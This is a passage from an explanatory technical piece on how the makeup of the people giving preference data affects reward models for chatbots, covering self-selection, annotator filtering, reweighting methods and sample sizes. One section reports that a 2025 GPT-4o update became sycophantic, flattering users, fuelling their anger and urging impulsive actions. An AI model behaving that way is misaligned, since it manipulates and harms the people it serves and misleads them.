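The simulations were much better at reproducing the models' overall popularity. Their scores correlated with those from human rankings at 0.98 and 0.99. High correlations are fairly easy to get with only four models, though, and the version given the real conversations still put the top two in the wrong order.

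The simulated users also differed from real participants in ways that would affect a preference dataset. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model shown as best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, although the order was random. Real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users preferred general policy topics such as universal basic income, while only real participants raised abortion, immigration to the UK or the Israel–Palestine conflict. The simulated users also resembled one another much more than real participants did.

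GPT-4o is an old model by now, and Kirk and colleagues point out that more advanced simulation methods exist. But researchers can check even a better simulator only against people who answered. If non-returners differ from returners with the same profile, a simulator could match every returner perfectly and still be wrong about the non-returners it is supposed to replace.

### Ratings that users volunteer

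Chatbot users can often rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but rating is optional, so the ratings come from users who feel like reacting. The following invented figures show how this could reverse a comparison between two styles of reply.

| | Agreeable reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who like it | 600 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up | 60 (10% of those who like it) | 21 (3%) |
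| Thumbs-down | 8 (2% of those who don't) | 24 (8%) |
| Positive share of ratings | 88% | 47% |

More users like the blunt reply, but those who enjoy flattery are more likely to click a rating than those who appreciate a correction. The agreeable reply therefore gets 68 ratings and the blunt reply gets 45, so the agreeable reply has more influence on a model trained on these ratings.

Thumbs ratings helped make GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

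OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that in some cases the model's memory of a user made the problem worse. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

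OpenAI does not list self-selection among the causes, and it gives no figures on how many users rate replies or who they are. The episode is therefore good evidence that thumbs data can push a model in a bad direction, but not that the people who clicked were unusual. PRISM-X suggests they need not have been. Its participants had to rate every model, yet they still rated more sycophantic conversations higher, by 2.25 points out of 100 for each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale, after adjusting for length and three other traits. If most users share this bias, getting every user to click would not remove it.

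Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

### Filters as nonresponse

Developers create nonresponse themselves when they exclude annotators for poor quality. Some checks don't depend on opinions, such as a survey instruction to choose yellow, which identifies people who haven't read the question. Eckman and colleagues also describe test items with known labels, which work well when the label is a fact. In preference data, the "known" answer may just be the developer's own preference, and the test then removes people who don't share it.

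Agreement with the majority is an even riskier criterion. In the earlier example with two groups, group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons and ranks the responses a, b, c, while group 2 ranks them b, c, a. Group 1 agrees with the majority on all three pairs, while group 2 agrees only that b is better than c. A rule that excluded anyone who disagreed with the majority more than half the time would remove all of group 2, even though its members' answers are perfectly consistent.

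A much weaker filter would also change the result. Under uniform sampling, a wins only if more than two thirds of the comparisons come from group 1, so b wins when group 1 supplies 60%. If a quality check removes a third of group 2 and nobody from group 1, group 1's share rises to 0.60/0.867 = 0.69. The Borda score of a rises from 0.567 to 0.628, that of b falls from 0.633 to 0.603, and a wins. This check discards only 13% of the data, and every remaining comparison could be excellent. Removing slightly more than a quarter of group 2 would be enough to change the winner.

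### What inconsistent annotators have in common

Ghafouri and colleagues studied what such a filter might do to real data. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They first looked at pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they count. Their robustness check, which used the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool, gave 55%.

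Some of the contradictions are hard to read as opinions. One PRISM participant saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one annotator rated a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and rated a reworded version 0.

For the analysis of filtering, which covered only PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

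inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same annotator's ratings

The ratio is near 1 when knowing a prompt's theme doesn't help predict the annotator's rating, and near 0 when the annotator rates all prompts on a theme alike. Most annotators had average ratios below 1.

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the other half did, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The detailed results show that the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift that filtering causes. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by roughly half as much, or 6.6 points.

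Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority label, harmful or harmless, on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, 17 prompts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some closely divided prompts, so comparing the results with that would show how many of the flips are due to consistency.

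Ghafouri and colleagues interpret much of the inconsistency as noise. If they are right, people without a real opinion lower the average harm rating, and the filter brings it closer to what people with real opinions think. The contradictory scores for identical items support this interpretation, as does their finding that demographic, political and psychological traits explain almost none of the differences in inconsistency. The filter is therefore unlikely to remove mainly one demographic group.

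The filter removes a point of view, because the excluded annotators are more permissive on average. The inconsistency ratio can also penalise careful judgment. An annotator might rate a question about protecting children from abuse at 5 and a request for help with abusing them at 95. Both prompts concern child harm, so the annotator's variance within that theme is high. Someone who rates both at 90 because they mention abuse gets a much lower ratio. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from annotators who react to the topic instead of the request.

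The ratio therefore doesn't justify excluding people, even though the contradictions on identical items are real. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

Repeating identical items is a better test, and they recommend it as a cheap first step. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with enough other items in between that people don't remember their answers.

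Even this test can confuse a weak preference with carelessness. Someone who chooses one response 75% of the time has a real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, but will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who guesses. With 20 repeated pairs, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 11 points, so a strict cut-off would exclude many people with mild preferences along with the guessers. The remaining annotators would have stronger preferences than the population, much as if the developer had discarded ties.

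A developer can reduce the risk by using repeated items with clear right answers to catch carelessness, and by keeping the excluded judgments. The developer can then fit the reward model with and without those judgments to see whether the filter changes which responses rank first. If it does, the developer has to decide whether the excluded annotators were careless or disagreed, and can't find out by collecting more data from those who passed the filter.

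## When reweighting corrects a skewed sample and when it cannot

A developer who ends up with the wrong mix of annotators can still change how much each comparison counts. If men supplied 80% of the comparisons but make up half of the users, counting each comparison from a woman four times gives men and women equal weight. Pollsters do this routinely. Reweighting works when the annotators from each group have, on average, the same preferences as the members of that group who did not annotate. Developers can rarely check whether this is true.

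### How to calculate the weights

In the earlier example of a product with 1,000 users, each person's weight was one divided by their inclusion probability, a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. A developer who draws prompts at random from a log knows these probabilities, but has to estimate them for people who volunteered through a website. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which introduces Meta's open-source software of the same name, describes several ways to estimate them.

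Poststratification sorts people into groups whose population shares are known, and gives everyone in a group the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

A group with half its proper share of the sample gets a weight of 2. This amounts to estimating each group's inclusion probability from the number of its members who took part. But the number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Five age bands, two genders, four levels of education and five regions make 200 groups, so a pool of 1,000 annotators would have five people in each on average, and probably nobody in some.

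Raking needs only the population totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match the population's age distribution, then adjusts them again to match its levels of education. The second adjustment disturbs the match on age, so raking repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. In the following invented example, young people make up 40% of the population and graduates 30%.

| Group | Share of annotators | Share after raking | Share of the population |
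|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 40% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Young non-graduates | 20% | 24.5% | 20% |
| Older graduates | 20% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Older non-graduates | 20% | 45.5% | 50% |

Raking matches the population totals for age and education, but it leaves young graduates at 15.5% instead of 20% because it preserves the sample's link between age and education. Young people's odds of having a degree are twice those of older people in the sample, but five times as high in the population. Sarig and colleagues are therefore less inclined to recommend raking for conclusions about a subgroup, such as young adults.

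Propensity weighting can handle more characteristics at once. The developer combines the annotators with a second sample that represents the population, then fits a model to estimate p, the chance that a person in the combined sample with given characteristics comes from the annotator pool. Each annotator gets a weight of (1 − p)/p. An annotator with characteristics typical of the pool, with p = 0.8, gets a weight of 0.25, while one with p = 0.2 gets 4.

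Multilevel regression with poststratification models people's answers instead of their chances of taking part. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, explain how it estimates the average answer in each group, pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, and adds up the groups in their population proportions. For one group, the estimate is

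(m_group + δ × m_all)/(1 + δ), with δ = v/(n × V)

Here m_group is the group's average, m_all is the overall average, v is the variance of answers within the group, n is the number of annotators in the group, and V is the variance between the averages of different groups. Suppose half of all annotators prefer a response, but three of the four annotators in one group prefer it. If group averages typically lie about 10 percentage points from the overall average, the estimate for this group is 54%. If 300 out of 400 annotators in the group had preferred the response, the estimate would be 74%.

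A developer could apply the same idea to a reward model by giving it the annotator's characteristics as input, then averaging its predicted choices over the population. Arletti and colleagues also describe "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of who takes part with a model of how people answer. With enough data, these methods give the right estimate if either model is correct.

### The weighted loss in the two-group example

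To use weights in training, the developer multiplies each term in the loss by the weight of the person who made the choice. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use a version for DPO. For a reward model it reads:

loss = −(1/Σ wᵢ) Σ (wᵢ/Nᵢ) Σ log σ(r(chosen response) − r(rejected response))

The last sum covers the Nᵢ comparisons that annotator i made, and the others cover all annotators. Dividing by Nᵢ gives fast workers no more influence than slow ones with the same weight. A developer who also over-sampled some prompts or response pairs can correct for that by multiplying each term by a further weight for the prompt and the pair.

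In the example with two groups and three responses, group 1 ranks the responses a, b, c and group 2 ranks them b, c, a. Group 1 makes up 60% of the population, and the developer samples the three responses uniformly. Response a wins only if more than two thirds of the weight comes from group 1, so b should win.

Suppose 75% of the annotators come from group 1, and everyone makes the same number of comparisons. The Borda scores are then 0.667 for a, 0.583 for b and 0.250 for c, so the reward model ranks a first. Poststratification gives group 1 a weight of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 and group 2 a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. The weighted Borda scores are 0.567 for a, 0.633 for b and 0.300 for c, so b ranks first. A sample with the right proportions would have given the same scores.

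### What has to be true for this to work

The weights gave the right answer because the example meets three conditions. Within each group, whether people joined had nothing to do with their preferences. People in both groups had some chance of joining. The developer also knew each group's share of the population.

Statisticians call the condition on who takes part "missing at random". The name is slightly misleading, because some people may be much more likely to take part than others. Participation may depend on any characteristic the developer has recorded and used in the weights, but among people who share those characteristics, it must not depend on what they would have answered.

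Suppose that a quarter of group 2 actually ranks the responses a, b, c, as group 1 does, but none of these people join, perhaps because they dislike giving feedback. In the whole population, 70% then rank a first (60% from group 1 and 10% from group 2), and a should win with a Borda score of 0.633 against 0.600 for b. The unweighted pool also puts a first, but only by luck. Weighting doubles the influence of the group 2 members who did join relative to group 1, as if they represented their whole group, and wrongly puts b first.

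The developer can't detect this from the comparisons, because the pool looks the same as before. They can only calculate how much hidden disagreement would change the result. Here, b stays ahead as long as less than a sixth of group 2 agrees with group 1.

If some of the missing people had joined, even at a low rate, and a recorded characteristic distinguished them, the developer could treat them as a third group and give them a large weight. If none joined, weighting cannot help because there are no responses to weight. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey meant to cover North America whose respondents all live in the United States. Weighting is unlikely to make those respondents represent Canadians, however much the researchers know about them.

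Errors in the population shares also matter. b wins only if Group 2 makes up more than a third of the population, so a developer who believes its share is 40% when it is 32% will choose the wrong response. A census can supply shares for a country's adults. A chatbot's developer may know little about its users beyond what they enter when they sign up, and nobody keeps a list of everyone the chatbot's answers affect.

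Pollsters have much more experience with these methods than AI developers do, and their results are mixed. Arletti and colleagues point to election forecasts in which multilevel regression with poststratification corrected very skewed samples. They also cite a review which concluded that weighting sometimes reduces the bias of volunteer samples but does not eliminate it. They say the choice of characteristics to adjust for matters more than the choice of method. Party loyalty and past votes predict people's votes well, but a census usually doesn't record them.

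Developers of language models probably face a harder version of this problem. Pollsters know that party loyalty predicts votes, and they can later check their estimates against the election result. Nobody has a similar set of characteristics that predict how people want a chatbot to answer. Ali and colleagues found differences between men and women, for example, but also a lot of disagreement within each group.

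### Tests on annotators' judgments

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested poststratification on labels for offensive tweets. Its method, PAIR, copies judgments instead of weighting them. It multiplies all the weights by a constant to bring them close to whole numbers, rounds them, and includes each judgment that many times. In the two-group example, multiplying 0.8 and 1.6 by 1.25 gives 1 and 2, so every comparison by group 2 would appear twice.

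The researchers started with 3,000 real tweets that many people had labelled, then simulated a population with two equally common types of annotator. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same margin, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. They built four training sets for each margin.

| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
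|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set to classify tweets. They mainly measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. This error grew with the skewed sets as the two types of annotator disagreed more, but with the adjusted set it stayed close to the error from the representative set.

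The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no classifications, hardly differed between the four sets. A model that predicts 70% instead of 80% still classifies the tweet as offensive, so its F1 score doesn't change. Similarly, a developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the response that most people prefer won't notice if it exaggerates the size of the majority.

PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which annotators had found in only 16.7% of cases. The adjusted model performed about as well as the skewed ones, and at some settings the model trained on the representative set was the worst calibrated. Eckman and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of positive labels. On tweets that divided the original annotators almost evenly, the adjusted and representative models again performed similarly, and both did better than the skewed ones.

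The researchers built the conditions for poststratification into the simulation, so the experiment shows that copying judgments works when those conditions hold. Annotator type was the only systematic source of disagreement, and the researchers knew every annotator's type and each type's share of the population. They acknowledge that real annotators are harder to sort into types. They also created only one version of each training set, so some of the instability in the hate speech results could be chance.

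Sana and colleagues used 57,750 preference comparisons by 1,394 people from PRISM. They applied a procedure for choosing citizens' assemblies by lot, which draws panels that match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and employment, while making the lowest chance any person has of being selected as high as possible. The largest panel they could fill had 145 members.

DemPO can train on a representative panel drawn from the pool, or on the whole pool with each person weighted by their chance of being on such a panel. Inverse-probability weighting divides by a population member's chance of entering the pool, whereas DemPO multiplies by a pool member's chance of entering a panel. Suppose the two-group pool has 750 people from group 1 and 250 from group 2, and a panel of 100 needs 60 from group 1 and 40 from group 2. Each person in group 1 then has an 8% chance of being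 on the panel, and each person in group 2 has a 16% chance. These chances have the same one-to-two ratio as the inverse-probability weights of 0.8 and 1.6.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and asked them 3,000 questions based on principles that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles. The model trained on weighted data beat the one trained on unweighted data 52.0% of the time, and the model trained on a single panel beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

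This is weak evidence for weighting. A win rate of 52.0% is small, and the gain may not come from the demographic weights, because the weighted training also gave people equal influence regardless of how many comparisons they had made. The panel's larger gain is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels they might have drawn, so better representation should help both models. The panel also beat PRISM's own census-matched US sample, although only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the US.

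Part of the reason may be that all the models trained for the same number of steps, so each of the panel's 5,737 comparisons appeared about 20 times and each comparison in the full dataset only twice. When the researchers shortened the training for the panel and the US sample, the ranking of the models stayed the same. But they trained on only one panel, which may by chance have contained people whose preferences suited the test. Repeating the experiment with ten different panels would show how much the result depends on who is on the panel.

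*Graph-Preference Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, deals with annotators who are connected to one another, for example through a social network or an institution. When people are invited by someone they know, those with many contacts are more likely to join. For example, someone with 20 contacts might be four times as likely to be invited as someone with five, and should then get a quarter of that person's weight. The method uses information about these relationships to weight annotators so that they better represent a chosen population. In tests on simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered that population's preferences more accurately than standard methods and reduced differences in performance between language groups. It requires the developer to know who is connected to whom, which few preference datasets record.

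### Weights learned from a target set

A developer can set the weights using a small set of trusted comparisons instead of demographic groups. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) choose the weights that make a reward model predict this target set well. They train the model for a while, calculate how slightly changing each training comparison's weight would have changed the model's loss on the target set, adjust the weights, and repeat.

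They applied this to about 155,000 comparisons from Arena. When the target set contained questions about science, mathematics and coding, learned weights reduced the loss on separate test questions from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little useful for these questions. The method also lowered the weights of comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users.

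The researchers then mixed 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had labelled. Without weights, adding the AI labels did not improve on the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source on its own.

Learning the weights takes a lot of computation, but weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion. A simple formula that calculates a weight from the text of the prompt and responses worked almost as well as learning a separate weight for each comparison, and it can be applied to data collected later.

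The method moves subjective decisions about which data are good into the choice of the target set, although Driss and colleagues present it as a way to reduce such decisions. If the target set came only from group 1 in the two-group example, group 2's comparisons of a with the other responses would make the model worse at predicting group 1's judgments. The method would tend to lower the weights of those comparisons, just as it does with comparisons from bots, because it cannot distinguish a minority's preference from a mistaken judgment.

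This is less worrying for science questions, where qualified people or automatic checks supplied the target labels. That case corresponds to Coyne's evidence role, in which competence matters more than representation. For questions of taste or values, the developer would need a target set from a representative sample of people. The developer might be able to afford a few thousand comparisons from a careful probability sample even if it could not afford 155,000, and could use them to weight a much larger and cheaper dataset.

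### When nobody recorded the groups

Most preference datasets don't record which group an annotator belongs to, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that the comparisons can be used to set an upper limit on each group's size. They define a group as the people who share a favourite response, and aim for a model that gives each response about as often as people name it as their favourite.

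The limit comes from each response's worst win rate. If only 40% of people prefer b to a, then at most 40% can have b as their favourite, because everyone whose favourite is b prefers it to a. Write uᵢ for the lowest win rate of response i against any other response. The method gives response i with probability

uᵢ / Σ uⱼ

In the two-group example with the correct 60/40 population, response a wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, so its limit is 0.6. The limit for response b is 0.4 because it wins 40% of its comparisons with a, and the limit for response c is 0 because it never beats b. These limits add up to 1, so the model would give response a 60% of the time and response b 40% of the time, matching the groups' shares exactly without data on who belongs to which group.

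Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal what share of people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every comparison is evenly split, as it would be in a second population where half ranked them b, a, c and half ranked them c, a, b. Nobody in the first population ranks b first, but half of the second does. The method would give each response a third of the time in both populations. Kim and colleagues prove that each response's frequency is at least 1/Σuⱼ times the share of people who rank it first. This factor is two thirds here, and a developer can calculate it from the comparisons.

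Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee every group a share and always choose a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. They add a setting that moves the model gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version gave every group at least 49% of its share and won 60% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film. Standard RLHF won 78% of comparisons but gave at least one group nothing.

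The results with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, were less clear. The test used a general set of prompts and simulated groups of users. When the groups wanted different styles, the fraction of its share that the worst-served group received rose from 0.38 with DPO to 0.50, but it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they wanted different levels of expertise. An AI model classified which group each response suited, which adds noise.

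This method does not correct a skewed sample, because it reproduces the shares in the annotator pool. If 75% of the annotators came from group 1, it would give response *a* 75% of the time. To match population shares, a developer still needs a representative sample or weights. Proportional shares may also disappoint individual users. With a 60/40 population, a model that always chooses *a* gives 60% of people their favourite, while the proportional model gives people their favourite only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), because its responses don't depend on who the user is.

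### Problems that weights leave in place

Reweighting changes how much each judgment counts, but it can't correct a bad judgment. If annotators click on the longer response without reading it, the result still depends on careless clicks after some annotators are given more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether annotations reflect real preferences before asking how to combine them. Reweighting also can't recover how strongly people feel, because a comparison records only which response they chose.

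Weights make no difference if the model can match every preference, because the result from Gopalan and colleagues about the number of comparisons of each kind applies to weights too.

A reward model with no information about the annotator can't match the preferences of two groups that disagree, but this exception can apply if the model receives the annotator's group as an input. It can then learn that group 1 ranks a first and group 2 ranks b first, whatever the proportions in the data. The developer still needs the population shares to combine the two sets of predictions into one ranking, as in multilevel regression with poststratification. Because this weighting happens after training, the developer can change the target population without training the reward model again.

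### Weights that fade during training

Large neural networks can also be insensitive to importance weights for a different reason. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photos, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks assigned more photos to the class with the higher weight. After enough passes through the data, the effect of most weights had disappeared.

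The reason is that the networks could classify every training example correctly. A simple model has to make some errors, and the weights influence where it makes them. A network that makes no errors has no such trade-off, but training continues to push the scores further apart. When a score difference d is large, the weighted loss on a comparison is approximately

w × e^(−d) = e^(−(d − log w))

A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the score difference by log 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when the differences are around 5, but very little once they reach 500.

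The weights could lose their effect with preference data, because most prompts appear only once. A large reward model could memorize every recorded choice, even those of annotators who disagree, since they rarely judge the same pair. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights' effect faded even after they had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the photos. But if two annotators make opposite choices on the same pair, no score difference fits both, and the weights continue to matter however long training lasts.

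Later work supports the main finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why the effect fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the image experiments and found the same pattern. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an alternative called importance tempering, which researchers have reported to be effective in networks large enough to fit all their training data.

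Fading is probably not a serious problem in most preference training, because it takes many passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their influence, while developers typically trained that model for three or four. Sana and colleagues made two passes over their weighted data, so fading is unlikely to explain their small gain. Driss and colleagues made a single pass when they transferred their weights to larger models, and the weights clearly made a difference.

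A developer who does train for many passes has other options. Penalising large parameters preserves some of the effect of weighting, but the strength of that effect then depends on the penalty as well as the weights. Removing data worked better in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. In the two-group example, discarding half of group 1's comparisons would turn a 75/25 pool into a 60/40 one without weights, but would lose 37.5% of the data. The effect of copying group 2's comparisons, as PAIR does, would probably fade like that of weighting, because the copies add no new examples for the network to fit.

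### What to record, and what it costs in privacy

A developer can't calculate most of these weights after the fact unless someone kept the right records.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An anonymous identifier for each annotator | Giving people equal influence and linking their judgments |
| Characteristics related to joining and to preferences | Poststratification, raking and propensity weighting |
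| The inclusion probability of each prompt and response pair | Reweighting the data to a different mix of prompts or opponents |
| Where each annotator came from, and who declined | Estimating how those who joined differ from those who didn't |
| Discarded comparisons and the reason for discarding them | Checking whether a quality filter changed the result |

Inclusion probabilities for prompts and pairs are easy to record, because the developer's own software does the sampling and can save them at no risk to anyone. Annotators' characteristics are harder to record. Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to identify which ones affect both participation and judgments, then asking annotators about them in the same terms as a census or a good survey. A question about education is not much use for weighting if its categories don't match the official ones. Annotators also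 sometimes give false answers, particularly if they think the answer decides whether they get the job.

Sana and colleagues note that few public preference datasets contain detailed demographics, and that using such data raises concerns about privacy and misuse. If each of their seven characteristics had only four categories, there would be 16,384 possible combinations, about 12 for every annotator in the pool. Many annotators would be the only one with their combination, so someone who knew a few facts about a person could find their record. An identifier that links all of an annotator's comparisons would then expose everything that person wrote and chose, including conversations about religion or abortion.

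Publishing the weights without the characteristics reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An unusually large weight suggests that the person belongs to a rare group, and Eckman and colleagues warn that weights can raise confidentiality concerns. Weights calculated for US adults are also useless to someone studying what users in India prefer. A developer can instead keep the characteristics private, calculate new weights for outside researchers on request, and publish those weights only in broad bands. Researchers could then study other populations without seeing anyone's details, but they would have to trust the developer's calculations.

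## How many people, prompts and judgments are needed

The number of comparisons in a dataset usually overstates how much information it contains, because comparisons by the same person tend to be similar. Someone who likes short replies will keep choosing them, and their hundredth such choice tells us little about what other people prefer. Precision therefore depends on the number of people and prompts as well as the number of comparisons.

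### Judgments from the same person

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people choose the shorter of two replies. Each annotator makes m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. The variance of the estimate is larger than it would be with the same number of independent comparisons by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If everyone made 67 and ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 4.3, so 100,000 comparisons would be worth about 23,000 independent ones.

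The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but a fairly modest one. It results if people choose the shorter reply half the time on average and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The correlation also depends on the question. It might be close to zero when people judge which of two sums is correct and much higher when they judge which of two jokes is offensive, so the design effect can vary between questions in the same dataset.

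The 100,000 comparisons come from about 1,500 people making 67 each. However many more comparisons these people make, the total will never be equivalent to more than 1,500/0.05 = 30,000 independent comparisons. Recruiting another 1,500 people to make 67 comparisons each would raise the equivalent number from 23,000 to 46,000.

Unequal workloads make the problem worse. The formula still works approximately with Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ in place of m, where mᵢ is the number of comparisons by person i. This is the average workload, weighted by each person's share of the comparisons. If 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's 169,000 public comparisons, that average is at least 5,400. For a question on which annotators differ enough that ρ = 0.05, the whole dataset would be equivalent to at most about 620 independent comparisons. With ρ = 0.01, it would be equivalent to at most about 3,000.

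### How many people a small margin requires

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for how many independent comparisons it takes to show that people prefer one model to another. If the true win rate is ½ + δ, then

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

comparisons give a 90% chance of a result that is significant at the usual 5% level. That means about 263 comparisons for a win rate of 60%, 1,052 for 55% and 26,300 for 51%.

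These numbers rise when the same people make repeated judgments. With a win rate of 55% and ρ = 0.05, the requirements are as follows.

| Comparisons per person | People needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| 10 | 153 | 1,530 |
| 67 | 68 | 4,556 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 54,000 |

With 52 people or fewer, no number of comparisons would be enough. InstructGPT's pool of about 40 people would be too small even if OpenAI had drawn it at random.

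The cheapest workload depends on what it costs to find people. If recruiting and training someone costs R and each comparison costs c, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

m = √((R/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With $20 to recruit someone and $1 per comparison, that is about 19 comparisons each.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Six pairs had win rates between 40% and 60%, and a typical one of these would need about 500 votes to detect a difference. When a test shows no difference between two models, the reason may therefore be that it had too few votes.

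Lee also found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors. This is unsurprising, because Arena's visitors rarely enter the same prompt. The result doesn't show whether votes by the same visitor are correlated. Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, so any such correlation probably has little effect on the standard errors unless a few people voted many times.

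### Prompts as a second set of clusters

Judgments on the same prompt can also resemble each other. For example, most people might want a short reply to a factual question and a longer one to a request for advice. Each comparison then belongs to two clusters, one for its annotator and one for its prompt. The clusters cross because an annotator judges responses to many prompts, and many annotators can judge responses to the same prompt.

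Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, models such data as an overall average plus an effect of the row, an effect of the column, and leftover noise. With people as rows and prompts as columns, the variance of the average over N judgments is

(ν_people × σ²_people + ν_prompts × σ²_prompts + σ²_noise)/N

Each σ² is the variance from one source, and each ν is the ratio Σm²/Σm for people or for prompts. In 100 million film ratings from Netflix, ν was about 646 for the raters and 56,200 for the films. If all the variation came from differences between films, those 100 million ratings would be equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones.

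If each person makes m comparisons, each prompt gets k judgments and nobody judges the same prompt twice, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ_people + (k − 1)ρ_prompts. The next table uses 100,000 comparisons, 67 per person, with ρ_people = 0.05 and ρ_prompts = 0.10.

| Number of prompts | Judgments per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.3 | 23,000 |
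| 5,000 | 20 | 6.2 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 104 | 960 |

The last row matters only if the developer wants to draw conclusions about other prompts. If the 100 prompts are the whole target population, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the developer needs to account only for clustering by person.

To calculate a standard error that allows for one kind of cluster, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them. Write e for a judgment's outcome minus the overall average. For clusters of people, the variance is

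V_people = (1/N²) Σ (sum of e over one person's judgments)²

where the outer sum covers all the people. Consistent leanings add up within a person instead of cancelling out, so they increase the variance. In one of Miller's real examples, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when each question counted as independent. That is a design effect of about 9.

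For two crossed sets of clusters, the developer calculates the same quantity three times and combines the results:

standard error = √(V_people + V_prompts − V_both)

In V_both, each cluster contains only judgments by the same person on the same prompt, which the first two terms count twice. The formula needs a reasonable number of both annotators and prompts. With 20 annotators, the standard error itself is poorly estimated.

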